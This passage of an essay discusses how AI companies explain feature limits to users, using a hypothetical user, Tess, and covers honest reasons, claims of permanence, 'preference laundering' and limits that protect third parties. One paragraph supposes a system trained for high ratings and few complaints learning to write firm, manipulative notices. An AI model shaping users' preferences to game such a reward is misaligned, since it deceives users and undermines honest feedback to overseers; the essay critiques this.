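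The result is harder to interpret for sweet lemons. If Tess has the memory back and still gives the notes page a 5, she may have learned to use it well or may still be rationalizing. Comparing her with users who tried the notes page without losing the memory would help separate these explanations.

Giving a reason for a limit lets users object to the right thing. If the company says the memory costs too much to run, Tess can offer to pay for it, and if it says the memory leaked private data, she may decide she doesn't want it. The company should also ask her separately how much she wants the memory and whether she objects to its removal.

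Giving a reason for a limit can also distort users' ratings. Saying that a model is too powerful to release advertises it, and explaining a safety limit in detail may show people how to get round it. Users may also accept a false reason. If a company withdraws a feature to save money but blames privacy, users will be calmer but their ratings will be unreliable. A company that can't disclose its full reason can at least say what kind of reason it is and that it is leaving out some details.

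Companies should also say truthfully whether a limit is final, though often they don't know. "We have no plans to restore this, and we will look at it again in October" may be accurate, but it will probably keep some people hoping. A truthful announcement that a feature has gone for good lets people make other plans, but it binds the company to a decision it may regret. It may also lead to fewer complaints, so the company could learn less about what it has taken away.

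A company could exploit this by calling every limit final. If it intends to review the decision, that is a lie, even if, as its defenders might say, Tess is happier with a notes page she rates at 5 than pining for a memory she rates at 7. The lie discourages her from objecting while an objection could still make a difference, and the company could then cite her contentment as evidence that it was right. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become part of what its users want.

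A company that makes a limit permanent just to quiet people isn't lying, but its decision has much the same fault as a lie. The company chooses permanence for its effect on Tess's opinions, and she loses any chance of getting the memory back. The company would probably not want to publish the explanation "we made this permanent so that you would stop complaining". To keep people paying for subscriptions, a company can also manipulate them in the opposite direction by hinting that a feature may return.

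This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. If a system writes its own notices and is trained to get high ratings and few complaints, it may learn that firm wording works best. The remedy is to check each notice for accuracy instead of judging it by complaints and satisfaction. Users have some reason to care about this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the most disliked trait was trying to influence users, which 18 per cent of respondents opposed. Many wanted AI to be neutral or to leave decisions to people, though they were presumably thinking of opinions, not notices about features.

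### Limits that protect other people

Suppose Tess asks the assistant to imitate her ex-husband's voice in a call to his bank, and it refuses. She may then want this more, or come to prefer writing the bank an honest letter. Neither change affects the reason for refusing, which is the harm to her ex-husband and the bank. The company doesn't need to show that she accepts the limit, and it can't defend a bad limit meant to protect other people by showing that she has got used to it.

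This differs from withdrawing the memory to save money, or to stop Tess from relying on it too much. If the company claims to be acting for her good, it needs to know what is good for her, and ratings shaped by its own limit are poor evidence of that.

Most of the objectives for changing preferences consider only one user at a time, so someone has to add the interests of people outside the conversation. Applied to Tess alone, ParetoUD leaves out her ex-husband, so it could count the refusal against the system. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the related problem that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination or violence.

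Users' ratings still matter when several limits would protect other people equally well. For example, the company might block all voice imitation, or allow it only with the speaker's verified consent. If both prevent impersonation, it should choose the one that takes less away from users, and estimate that loss from ratings its limits haven't inflated or depressed. It should also say whom the limit protects and from what, because a company that wants to save money on voice imitation has an incentive to call the cut a safety measure.
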